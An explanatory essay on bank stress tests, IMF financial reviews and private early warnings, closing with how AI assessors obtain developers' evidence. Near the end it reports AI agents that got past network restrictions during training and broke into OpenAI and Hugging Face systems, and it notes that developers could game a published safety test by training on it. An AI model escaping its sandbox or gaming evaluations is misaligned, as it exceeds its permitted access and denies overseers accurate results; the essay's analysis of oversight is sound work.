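Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed the July 2010 stress test. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue from the EU and the IMF, with up to €35 billion of it for the banks. The Irish central bank then tested the country's banks again and hired an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, to estimate their loan losses. The central bank concluded that Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland needed €18.5 billion between them.

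Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, easily passed the 2011 test, with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent against a pass mark of 5 percent. Less than three months later, in October, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up. Dexia had bought long-term bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test measured capital, so it could not have detected this problem. Credit Suisse's healthy capital ratio in 2023 likewise did not show that its depositors would leave.

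The tests' treatment of losses explains the difference better than their pass marks do. The American test required common equity of only 4 percent of risk-weighted assets, but the European tests were lenient about losses, above all those on government bonds, which investors feared most. In 2010, banks counted losses only on the government bonds they held for trading, although they planned to keep most of their bonds to maturity. In 2011 they had to allow for some losses on those too, but the test did not assume that any government would default. Including a Greek default would have been awkward for European supervisors, because it would have looked like an official prediction. Greece defaulted in March 2012, and its private bondholders lost more than half of the face value of their bonds.

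The 2011 test's verdicts were poor, but not because of secrecy. The test published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each government's debt. This detail made the test useful, because analysts could apply their own assumptions about Greece to the figures and work out which banks would be in trouble.

The lack of a backstop was probably a large part of the problem. The euro area had no common fund that could put capital directly into banks, and several governments were themselves struggling to borrow. A supervisor that announced a €100 billion gap would have had to explain who would fill it. The EBA was in that position by December 2011, when it told banks to find €115 billion, 46 times the July figure, after raising the required capital ratio to 9 percent and counting market losses on government bonds. The July exercise had tested something different, but investors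 had already been asking for months whether banks had enough capital to cover those losses.

### How investors reacted

Event studies of these announcements compare a bank's share price around the announcement with what movements in the wider market would predict. Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared the American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. The 2009 American test had a large positive effect on the tested banks' shares, and the effect shrank in later American tests. The 2011 European test was the only one with a large negative effect. They concluded that the way authorities ran a test could matter more than its pass mark or the amount of data published. With so few tests to compare, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the history.

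An average price change can also hide investors' reactions. If good news lifts one bank's shares by 3 percent and bad news cuts another's by 3 percent, the average change is zero, although investors learned something about both. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner therefore measured the size of each movement regardless of direction. They found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around the announcements, especially for riskier banks with more debt. They found no sign that investors had stopped doing their own research and were relying on the government's instead.

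Investors sometimes know part of a stress test's results in advance. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that by May 2009 investors had largely worked out which American banks would need capital, but not how much. Share prices fell at banks whose capital gaps were larger than expected. *Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) found no evidence that investors had anticipated the results of the 2011 European test. It also found that share prices responded to both the projected losses and the facts about what each bank owned.

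These studies show that test results contain news, but not that the news is correct. Share prices would also respond to a convincing mistake.

### When publishing results does harm

Publishing accurate results can also do damage. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, accept that disclosure helps investors discipline banks but describe several problems. Creditors may overreact to a bad result and start a run. Banks may choose investments that look good in the test over better ones. Traders may gather less information themselves, so supervisors would learn less from market prices. Disclosure can also stop banks from sharing risks, because a bank can't insure against a loss once everyone knows which bank will suffer it.

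*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models that last cost. In a simplified version, ten banks each have one asset to sell and must raise $8 billion to survive. Five of the assets are worth $12 billion and five $2 billion, but only the regulator knows which. Buyers pay what they expect an asset to be worth.

| What the regulator publishes | What buyers pay | Banks that survive |
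|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7 billion for every asset | 0 |
| Every bank's result | $12 billion or $2 billion | 5 |
| A "pass" for the five strong banks and three weak ones | $8.25 billion for those that pass, $2 billion for the others | 8 |

The vague result saves the most banks without deceiving buyers, who know that three of the eight passing banks are weak but not which three. In better times, disclosing nothing works best. If each weak asset were worth $6 billion, buyers would pay $9 billion for every asset and all ten banks would survive, but full disclosure would cause five to fail.

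This only works if buyers trust the regulator to pass no more than three weak banks. If they suspect that it has passed a fourth, they will pay only about $7.6 billion for each passing asset, and all nine banks will fail, including the strong ones. Something similar may have happened in Europe, where regulators passed 84 of 91 banks, making it hard for the sound ones to benefit from passing.

If the government in this example can put $6 billion into each weak bank, at a total cost of $30 billion, the regulator can publish every result and all ten banks will survive. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Runs versus Lemons*, a formal model in which governments with stronger finances can safely reveal more about their banks. The backstop therefore strengthens the weak banks and removes the regulator's main reason to hide their results.

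### The latest results

The EBA published the results of its most recent test in August 2025. The test covered 64 banks, which would lose €547 billion in a severe downturn set off by geopolitical conflict. Their combined capital ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points but stay above 12 percent. The EBA has not set a pass mark since 2016. Supervisors use the results as one input when deciding how much extra capital to ask of each bank under Pillar 2.

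Under the scenario in the American test of June 2026, 32 banks would lose $708 billion and their combined ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, but all of them would stay above the minimum. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this fall of 1.6 points was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The American and European falls are not directly comparable because the scenarios and methods differ.

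A small fall in capital can mean that banks are stronger or that the test is easier. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed the good result to the scenario's interest rates, not to better loans. The Federal Reserve's breakdown mostly supports this. Projected loan losses rose, but banks earned more interest because rates fell less than in the 2025 scenario and lending had grown. The Asian Banker's claim that the scenario was harder "across most variables" is less convincing. Commercial property, share prices and corporate bond spreads were harsher than in the 2025 scenario, but the economy shrank by 4.6 percent instead of 7.8 percent and house prices fell slightly less.

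The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall, as they usually do in a recession. Falling rates would have helped SVB, which failed because rates rose and its bonds lost value. A very severe scenario can still leave out the danger that brings down a particular bank. Barr reports that the Federal Reserve has also run scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one that combined a weak economy with high inflation.

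The 2025 results covered 22 banks and showed a fall of 1.8 points, but according to RegReport (2025), the Federal Reserve attributed part of the small decline to "unintended volatility" in its own models. Some banks' capital requirements could therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to their risks, which is a good reason to let outsiders check the models.

### Publishing the models

Banks had complained for years that they could not see how the Federal Reserve (the Fed) calculated their losses. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models and scenarios to public comment, and bank associations sued it the same month. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the Fed's Board voted 6–1 for a detailed proposal in October 2025. The Board released the models' equations, variables and coefficients, its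 reasons for choosing them, and the alternatives it had considered.

The Board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026) summarizes them. Each year the public can comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. For example, if its ratio falls by 3, 5 and 3 points in three successive tests, the average is 4 points both times. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their total.

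In the meantime it has frozen the buffers until 2027, so the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement. Most banks did not benefit from the freeze, and *DFAST 2026* (2026), an analysis by Risk.net, found that 16 missed out on a possible reduction.

One argument for openness is fairness. The test imposes a costly requirement on a named bank, and Bowman (2025) objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. The Federal Reserve also hopes that academics and analysts will find mistakes, and that banks will plan better when they know how much capital a new line of business will require. The Basel Committee publishes its G-SIB formula for similar reasons.

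Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the proposal and the only one against the final rules. He compares publishing the models to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. AI developers could do much the same with a published safety test by training their models on its questions.

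The example can support either side, since the banks did this without seeing the full models, and supervisors eventually caught it. Still, banks will probably do it more when they can look up exactly which assets have losses that the models underestimate. If many banks then buy the same assets, the test will have created a new systemic risk. One of the final rules may help a little. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks every year, and the larger loss will count, so hedging against only one will not be enough.

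Barr also expects public comment to weaken the test gradually, as banks complain about models that overstate their losses and stay silent about those that understate them. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr calculates that the proposed changes to the models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates of its income and expenses.

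His warning that public models go out of date has a precedent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, faced a stress test that their regulator had written into a public rule. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator had never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that its house price scenario was too mild. The Federal Reserve's yearly reviews should prevent anything so extreme, but every important change will now take longer.

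Leitner and Williams (2023) model this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, banks game the test if the regulator reveals it, but if the test is secret, a bank may decide not to make a useful loan because it cannot predict how the test will treat it. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier. Revealing part of the test is still sometimes better, for example when a capital shortfall would do little harm. Shortfalls at the largest banks can do enormous harm, which favours more secrecy for them than for smaller banks.

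Barr would avoid the dilemma by using fixed rules, rather than the test, to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private and change them quickly while still publishing each bank's results. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report, that Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, likewise wants the test to become a flexible supervisory tool. Barr concedes that fixed rules fit individual banks less well. Keeping the models private would also make mistakes like those of 2025 harder for outsiders to find, unless independent experts could examine the models in confidence.

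### What makes a result from secret data believable

A supervisor earns trust mainly by reporting bad news when there is any. Investors who already expected trouble had little reason to believe a test that found a capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion across 91 banks. A supervisor is much more likely to report bad news if someone can pay to fix the problem, so the money has to be in place before the results come out. Ireland had the money in place, and its central bank told all four banks it tested that they needed more capital.

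It also helps if someone with no stake in the answer checks the confidential data. The Irish central bank had the same kind of access to its banks before and after the 2010 test, but its judgement had lost credibility, so it brought in outsiders to estimate the losses. It paid them, which is a weakness, but they had less to lose from a high estimate than officials who had called the same banks sound.

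Publishing the details of a stress test lets readers replace an assumption they doubt with their own, as analysts did with Greek bonds in 2011. The scenario and each bank's main exposures are usually enough for this. Publishing the full equations also lets readers find errors in the models, but banks can then learn from them how to pass.

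## Outside review by the IMF: published assessments and private warnings

In 2011 Ireland's central bank paid an outside firm to estimate Irish banks' losses, because investors no longer trusted the central bank's judgement. The IMF offers countries a more regular outside check. It has reviewed the financial systems of most of its members, and it publishes each report if the government agrees. Twice a year, the IMF and the FSB also privately warn ministers and central bank governors about unlikely but severe dangers to the world economy.

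The IMF's published reviews are thorough but cautious, and in 2006 one of them favourably assessed Irish banks that needed rescuing within a few years. Its private warnings have been bolder, and some came early, but very few people hear them, and outsiders cannot tell how often they were wrong.

### A review from start to finish

The IMF and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Taking part was voluntary, and the United States had not yet had a review when the 2008 crisis began there. In 2010 the IMF made the reviews compulsory for countries whose financial problems could spread abroad.

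According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* page, countries with compulsory reviews now have one every five or ten years, depending on how easily they could transmit a shock. Any other country can ask for one. The 2025 round included China, Canada and Switzerland, which are on the five-year cycle, and Slovakia, whose previous review was in 2007. Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan volunteered. The IMF (2026) publishes a list of countries whose compulsory reviews or regular economic consultations are more than 18 months overdue, which puts some pressure on them.

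A review usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to a 2019 study by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the IMF's own work. First, the IMF and the national authorities discuss its timing and subjects. In the 2025 round, the team for France planned to stress-test the seven largest banks, and the team for China planned to look at how the country supervises its big technology firms.

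Before the main visit, the team writes an internal note with its preliminary view of the risks and its proposed recommendations. Other IMF departments comment on it, and management approves it. Drafting recommendations in advance keeps the visit focused, but it may also be one reason officials in several countries told the evaluators that the advice was generic.

The team usually includes outside experts. During its visits, it examines how well the financial system would withstand a shock, how well the authorities oversee the system, and whether they could manage a crisis. At the end of the last visit, the team gives the authorities a confidential document, the aide-mémoire, with its findings and recommendations. It then writes the Financial System Stability Assessment, a report for the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the IMF's member countries.

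An IMF team visited the euro area in November 2024 and in February and March 2025 for its latest review, and finished its report that June. The IMF published the report, *Euro Area Policies* (2025), on July 23. Governments do not have to follow its recommendations. In it, the IMF urged the euro area to introduce common deposit insurance, which it had already advocated in the mid-2010s.

Some reviews also grade the country's bank supervisors against the Core Principles, though a government can decline this part. The Basel Committee recommends two assessors with long experience as supervisors, who should check what supervisors do in practice as well as what the law says. For each principle, the assessors choose one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The Committee left a wide gap between the two middle grades, "largely compliant" and "materially non-compliant", to force assessors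 to make a clear statement.

An average review between 2013 and 2017 took about three years of staff time, which cost the IMF roughly $900,000. In 2018 the IMF set a normal limit of six years of staff time. A team with that much time cannot check a whole country's loans, so it relies heavily on what national supervisors know and are willing to share.

### Working with data the reviewers may not hold

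The IMF's *Indonesia* (2025), a technical note on a stress test of 105 banks, describes the analysis as "heavily dependent on supervisory data on individual banks' positions", which Indonesia's central bank and financial regulator had shared. The reviewers caution that their results are not directly comparable with those of the authorities' own stress tests, because the scenarios and methods differ.

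In other countries the law prevents supervisors from handing over such data. IMF staff told the evaluators that this was an important obstacle to finding weaknesses. National officials replied that they faced legal and practical limits and had tried hard to share what they could. The Basel Committee wants assessors to see supervisors' judgements of individual banks where the law allows it, and notes that "ad hoc arrangements" can often solve the problem of secrecy.

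Under one such arrangement, the national authority's staff do the calculation, so the IMF never receives the banks' confidential records. Suppose the IMF wants to know what would happen to 20 banks if house prices fell by 30 percent. It sends the scenario and the method to the authority, whose staff apply them to the records. They report back that three banks would fall below the minimum capital ratio and would need €4 billion between them.

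The IMF then has to trust that the staff used the right data and followed the method. It can check the method by including an invented bank whose result it already knows. It can check the data, up to a point, by asking for totals that should match the banks' published accounts. Neither check would reveal that a bank has classed bad loans as good ones. AI developers could likewise run an outsider's safety test without handing over the model, but the outsider would have to trust that they had tested the right version.

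The authority can also remove the banks' names and give the reviewers the rest of the data. This works better in Indonesia, which has more than a hundred banks, than in a country where one bank holds 40 percent of all deposits and anyone can recognise it by its size. The authority could hide the banks' sizes by dividing every figure by the bank's total assets. The reviewers could still calculate which banks would run short of capital, but not the amount of money each would need.

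Reviewers who read the files at the supervisor's office and leave with only their notes can follow a suspicion from one document to the next. US agencies now handle their banks' most sensitive material similarly. The main limit is time. A team that visits for a few weeks can read only a small sample, and the supervisor may have influenced which files it reads first.

Some officials doubted that more data would help. They told the evaluators that IMF staff lacked the resources to judge the quality of banks' assets independently and already received more data than they could analyse. Their argument is partly self-serving, since officials have their own reasons to limit what outsiders see, but it is plausible for a team with three staff-years to cover a whole country.

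Lack of data is a clearer problem when the IMF assesses the world's largest banks as a group. The evaluators thought the IMF could help develop stress tests for the global financial system, but only if it had more detailed data on the biggest institutions. The International Data Hub has much of that data but gives the IMF only aggregates.

### What a government can keep out of the published report

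The IMF needs the government's consent to publish a report, but silence normally counts as consent. The IMF's *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities* sets out the timetable. A government can object before the Executive Board finishes considering the report, or ask for 14 more days to decide, and then for another 14. After that the IMF publishes the report unless the government has objected. The IMF announces any objection publicly, which probably discourages objections, because investors will wonder what the report contains. A government can opt out of the silence rule, in which case the IMF needs its explicit consent.

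Most governments agree to publication. Between 2010 and the 2019 evaluation, countries published about two-thirds of their assessments. Those with the most important financial systems published 85 percent, and the rest published 55 percent. The overall rate has risen since. *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the 22 assessments the Board considered from 2021 to 2023 were published.

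Governments can also ask the IMF to delete passages before publication. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) allows this for market-sensitive material only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is not already public.
- It matters to markets in the near term.
- It is specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction.

If a report said that a particular bank would run out of cash within a month of its foreign lenders withdrawing, that sentence would probably qualify for deletion before publication. A sentence saying that the country's supervisor is not independent enough of the banks would have to stay, even if it embarrassed the minister, because the rules forbid deletions for political reasons. The government can also ask the IMF to remove operational details of a policy that early disclosure would seriously undermine. The Executive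 Board still sees the full text, including any deleted passages.

The IMF used to delete more text from its published country reports. *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005) reported that about a third of them had deletions. Most deletions concerned weaknesses in the financial sector or possible effects on exchange rates. The sensitive subjects included troubled banks and the probability of a crisis, so the public often missed the passages that would have been most useful as a warning.

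Formal deletions from financial assessments are now rare. Mandel and colleagues count these assessments together with some other types of document, and governments made only 28 deletion requests for the whole group from 2021 to 2023. The IMF granted about three. Deletions therefore explain little of the caution in recent reports.

Direct negotiation should not explain it either, because IMF staff may not negotiate their reports with governments or show them drafts. But the rules exempt several documents in these reviews, including the aide-mémoire, the technical notes and the detailed grading of supervisors. Officials can therefore dispute many findings before the Board receives the main report. This helps catch mistakes, but it also lets officials argue for milder wording.

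The technical notes are also outside the main publication policy. The IMF adds a general disclaimer that it may have deleted material from them, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular note is complete.

The staff's own caution probably influences the wording most. The evaluators observed that people generally want the IMF to be a "ruthless truth-teller", but that on financial matters it has to avoid setting off the crisis it is warning about. Staff who know investors will read a report have good reason to write it carefully from the start, and a record of deletions would not show what they decided not to write.

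### The favourable review of Ireland in 2006

The IMF reviewed Ireland's financial system in 2000 and again in 2006. In its second report, published that August, it concluded that the outlook for the system was positive and that the main banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. It also mentioned risks, including rising household debt and the banks' exposure to property. In September 2008 the Irish government had to guarantee its main banks' debts, and it eventually put about €64 billion into the banks.

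The reviewers could see the property boom in public data on house prices and total lending, but they underestimated how much the banks would lose when it ended. Confidential loan files might have helped by showing how much the banks had lent to a small number of property developers. But a team that trusted the banks' and supervisors' view of those loans would probably have reached the same conclusion.

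It is unclear whether any of the staff privately held a darker view, but the IMF's wider record suggests that most did not. *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance* (Zettelmeyer 2018), a study for the Independent Evaluation Office, cites an earlier finding that the IMF had failed to detect key risks before the global crisis. The IMF later took steps against groupthink among its staff, which would have made little sense if the staff had seen the danger and governments had made them delete their warnings.

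The IMF's favourable report may have made things worse. An Irish official who wanted stricter limits on property lending in 2007 would have had to explain why the IMF was less worried. A mistaken outside review can do more harm than none, because the reviewer's reputation makes the authorities' mistake more credible.

Because the 2006 report was published, anyone can compare it with what happened two years later and easily see the mistake. Later reviewers know that people will check their verdicts in the same way.

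### What the evaluators found in 2019, and what changed

The evaluators concluded that the reviews were among the IMF's best work on finance. The countries with the most important financial systems got the highest-quality reviews but arguably changed their policies less because of them than other countries did, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. A survey of the offices that represent countries on the Executive Board showed a similar pattern for stress tests:

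| Type of country | Learned about new risks from the IMF's stress tests | Found them a useful check on its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 22 percent | 44 percent |
| Emerging economies | 44 percent | 74 percent |
| Low-income countries | 90 percent | 60 percent |

Rich countries run their own stress tests, usually every year, with data that the IMF may not see. In many poorer countries the IMF's review is the main independent assessment of the financial sector, and sometimes the only one. Yet about two-thirds of the review program's resources went to the 29 most important financial systems, and 46 countries had never had a review.

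The IMF still has reason to review rich countries. Their officials may be poor judges of what an outsider could teach them, and the 2008 crisis started in the United States, where officials had not asked for a review. The American authorities doubted that they would learn much from one, but thought it worthwhile because it ensured that other important countries were reviewed too. Some officials elsewhere used the IMF's recommendations to win domestic support for reforms they already wanted.

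Analysts at private firms recognised the reviewers' expertise but generally found the reports "too infrequent and too guarded" to show how risks were changing. Many officials also complained about timing, since a bank can change its risks completely in the 18 to 24 months a review takes. IMF staff asked about the recommendations in the first yearly consultation after a review, but by the second year they usually did little to follow up.

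The evaluators also cautioned that a major crisis had not yet tested the improvements the IMF had made since 2008. The next large test of a reviewed system was arguably the failure of Credit Suisse in 2023. The IMF had published a review of Switzerland's financial system in 2019, so a lack of outside review does not explain the failure.

In May 2021, the IMF completed its own review of the program, examining how the assessments had adapted to new kinds of risk, including climate change and the effects of the pandemic (IMF, 2021). *The Acting Chair's Summing Up 2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (IMF, 2021) records that Executive Board members also pointed to weaknesses in non-bank finance, an area where the G22, a forerunner of the G20, had called for better data in 1998. The members agreed that reviews of individual countries in a group such as the euro area should draw on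 the group's own review to avoid duplicating work.

Another review of the program was under way in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ONBC, the office that represents the Nordic and Baltic countries at the IMF.

Recent reports still tend to be cautious. In the IMF's *Portugal* (2026), the staff described the risks as moderate and advised the authorities to keep monitoring them as the economic cycle and the conflict in the Middle East developed. This assessment may well be accurate, but almost any outcome in Portugal would be consistent with it, so it will be hard to tell later whether the staff were right.

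### How the Early Warning Exercise works

In late 2008 the G20 asked the IMF and the FSB's predecessor to look together for dangers that ordinary forecasts leave out. The exercise covers tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. The IMF and the FSB have presented the results at the IMF's spring and annual meetings since 2009. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the IMF usually leads on economic risks and government debt over the medium to long term, while the FSB leads on nearer-term problems in financial regulation and supervision.

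The IMF (2010) explained in its paper on the method that the exercise looks for vulnerabilities, the underlying weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis, and does not try to predict when a crisis will happen. For example, a country's banks may have borrowed heavily in dollars for short periods. Nothing goes wrong as long as lenders keep renewing the loans, but a sudden rise in American interest rates could bring down several banks at once. Nobody can say when rates will jump, but analysts can measure the dollar borrowing and governments can limit it.

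The IMF uses several sources to find such weaknesses, rather than a single model. Its staff were already checking individual countries for signs of crisis, and they add market data, the views of traders, officials and academics, and their own judgement. The IMF (2009) had argued in its magazine that statistical tools needed to be supplemented in this way. The case for judgement is strong because a model built on past crises can miss a new kind of danger, as can a list of data gaps. But an outsider cannot repeat an analysis that depends on judgement, even with the same data.

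The team usually picks one or two emerging vulnerabilities and works out how a shock would spread from one market or country to others. Zettelmeyer, an economist then at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, read the outlines of every presentation from 2013 on and interviewed people who had prepared or attended them. He found the IMF's analysis imaginative and of a high standard.

He also found several warnings that came before the IMF's main published reports had analysed the same risk, or had done so in comparable depth:

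| Date of the warning | Danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Long stagnation in rich countries | It later became a focus of the IMF's published forecasts |
| April 2013 | Harm to emerging economies if the United States ended easy money badly | Emerging markets fell sharply from May 2013 |
| October 2013 | A slowdown in China | The IMF's published forecasts began to cover it six months later |
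| October 2014 | A crisis that starts in wealth management | The IMF published an analysis of similar depth in 2015 |
| April 2015 | American protectionism | The United States imposed broad new tariffs from 2018 |

The second warning shows why the IMF avoids predicting dates. The presenters treated the end of easy money as a medium-term risk, but the trouble began the following month, when the Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds.

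These examples are impressive, but they don't show how reliable the exercise was, because Zettelmeyer did not count its false alarms or the dangers it missed. He was able to test the IMF's published *Global Financial Stability Report* more strictly, and found that it had discussed only one of six near-crises between 2013 and 2017 in any depth beforehand. The private exercise may have done better, or it may only look better because he listed its successes.

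### Who hears the warnings

The IMF briefs its Executive Board about a week before each presentation. Each of the 24 groups of countries on the Board can send two people to the presentation, so at most 48 people can represent the members. The presenters hand out no documents. The exercise produces no public document either, whereas the European Systemic Risk Board can vote to publish a warning.

The secrecy attracts very senior officials and lets them talk freely, but it also limits follow-up. Zettelmeyer found that attendees rarely brief their colleagues. The exercise therefore works mainly by changing the minds of a few ministers and governors, who then have to persuade their staff without a document to show.

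IMF staff can also raise the same risks in their regular talks with a country. Lipsky (2010), then the IMF's second-in-command, wrote in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that the exercise should lead to earlier action and better contingency plans. But there is little public evidence that the exercise has led any government to change a policy, and under these rules there might be none even if it had happened often.

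Outside critics have also been disappointed. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise*, an article on the Brookings website, argued that the exercise had fallen short of its potential, partly because the IMF and the FSB had not worked together as fully as they could. Five years later Zettelmeyer found that their presentations were still separate and very different in style.

From late 2016 to 2018, the IMF's part of the exercise turned to politics, technology and declining trust. Those were reasonable subjects at the time, but ministers then heard less in private about financial weaknesses. The exercise was originally meant to address those weaknesses, which are also the subject that requires the most care in published reports.

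Even a clear warning leaves governments with a hard choice. When officials presented early results in Istanbul in 2009, Jean-Pierre Landau of the French central bank called it a social choice, according to GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope*. Acting early may sacrifice growth to prevent a crisis that would never have come, but waiting may let a bubble grow too large. Landau wanted leaders to make that choice explicitly, though it is hard to see how they can do so in public when the warning is secret.

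### Whether secrecy makes a warning blunter

The IMF's private warnings are probably bolder because of how it prepares them. Its team works outside the normal hierarchy, skips the usual review by other departments and reports directly to the second-in-command. Confidentiality alone is unlikely to explain the tone, since the FSB speaks in the same closed session and Zettelmeyer found its presentations much closer to what international bodies already publish. The FSB's presentation draws on its members' views and goes to a committee of those members beforehand in case anyone objects.

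A confidential report may therefore still not be frank if the people it might criticise can object to the text first. A published report could be franker if its writers were more independent, but it would still need to leave out facts that could start a run.

Zettelmeyer suggested giving the private presentation to more audiences, such as deputy ministers and the IMF's own country teams. That would help the warnings reach people who can act on them, at some risk of leaks, but it would not help the public judge the exercise. To make that possible, the IMF and the FSB could publish the outlines after perhaps ten years, much as the International Data Hub's members could release their old reports. Zettelmeyer has shown that an outsider can learn from the outlines, and a full set would also include warnings of events that did not happen.

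## How AI assessors obtain developers' evidence today

The IMF's reviewers depend on national supervisors who have already obtained the banks' files. The international bodies that assess AI have no such supervisors to rely on, and in December 2026 they still work mainly from published research and developers' own disclosures. The European Union can demand more by law, and California receives some confidential reports. But the most detailed public assessments of a developer's unpublished evidence come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and works inside companies only with their agreement.

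| Assessor | Unpublished evidence it can see | Why the developer provides it |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and International AI Safety Report | None as of right | It chooses to |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | EU law, with fines |
| The EU's scientific panel | Documents that the European Commission has requested for it | EU law, if the AI Office agrees |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | State law, with fines |
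| British and American government institutes | Models to test, sometimes before release | Voluntary agreements |
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal reports, data and interviews with staff | An agreement with the company |

### What the UN panel worked from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the law requires some disclosures, but governments' experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. The panel also noted that reading a model's internal activity while it answers is a promising way to check its honesty. Outsiders can assess this method on closed models only with deeper access than they have now.

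The panel depends on developers for evidence. For example, it cites Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own policies as evidence that leading developers hold back models above certain risk thresholds. It adds that nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds.

The report ends by listing seven subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the misuse of biology. Developers' unpublished test results are not on the list, although some of them would probably help the panel assess the misuse of biology. The panel doesn't name anyone to fill these gaps, whereas the G20 named a body to fill almost every gap on its list of missing financial data. That is understandable in a preliminary report, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

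The International AI Safety Report also reviews existing research. Its outside reviewers included developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, who could correct its mistakes but had no duty to share unpublished results that would settle a disputed point. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the report's warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two does not amount to two independent findings.

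Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for warning about developers' self-assessment and then relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance. The request is fair and would take little effort to meet, but an explanation would not give the panel any new evidence. A panel that refused to use developers' figures would have little to report about the most capable models.

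### The September brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The panel's first single-subject brief covered an incident that outsiders could not have reconstructed on their own. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

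The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. OpenAI published a 37-page technical account in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). The panel, which has no power to demand files, released its brief less than four weeks later. Such a body can evidently work quickly once others have published the evidence.

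But OpenAI had brought in the outside investigators itself. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR's review was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, and METR openly acknowledged that it was not a full inquiry into the causes. Hugging Face's disclosures were a useful check because the company had its own records of the intrusion and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI.

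The choice of questions may have affected the panel's conclusions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treats a company's failures of design and oversight as misalignment, a technical fault in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The outside investigators had examined the models' behavior, so the panel had much better evidence about the models than about OpenAI managers' decisions. The critics overstate their case a little, because the panel's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Still, an assessor that cannot choose which records to read will find it hard to apportion blame.

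### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that resemble a bank supervisor's. It can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for this, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

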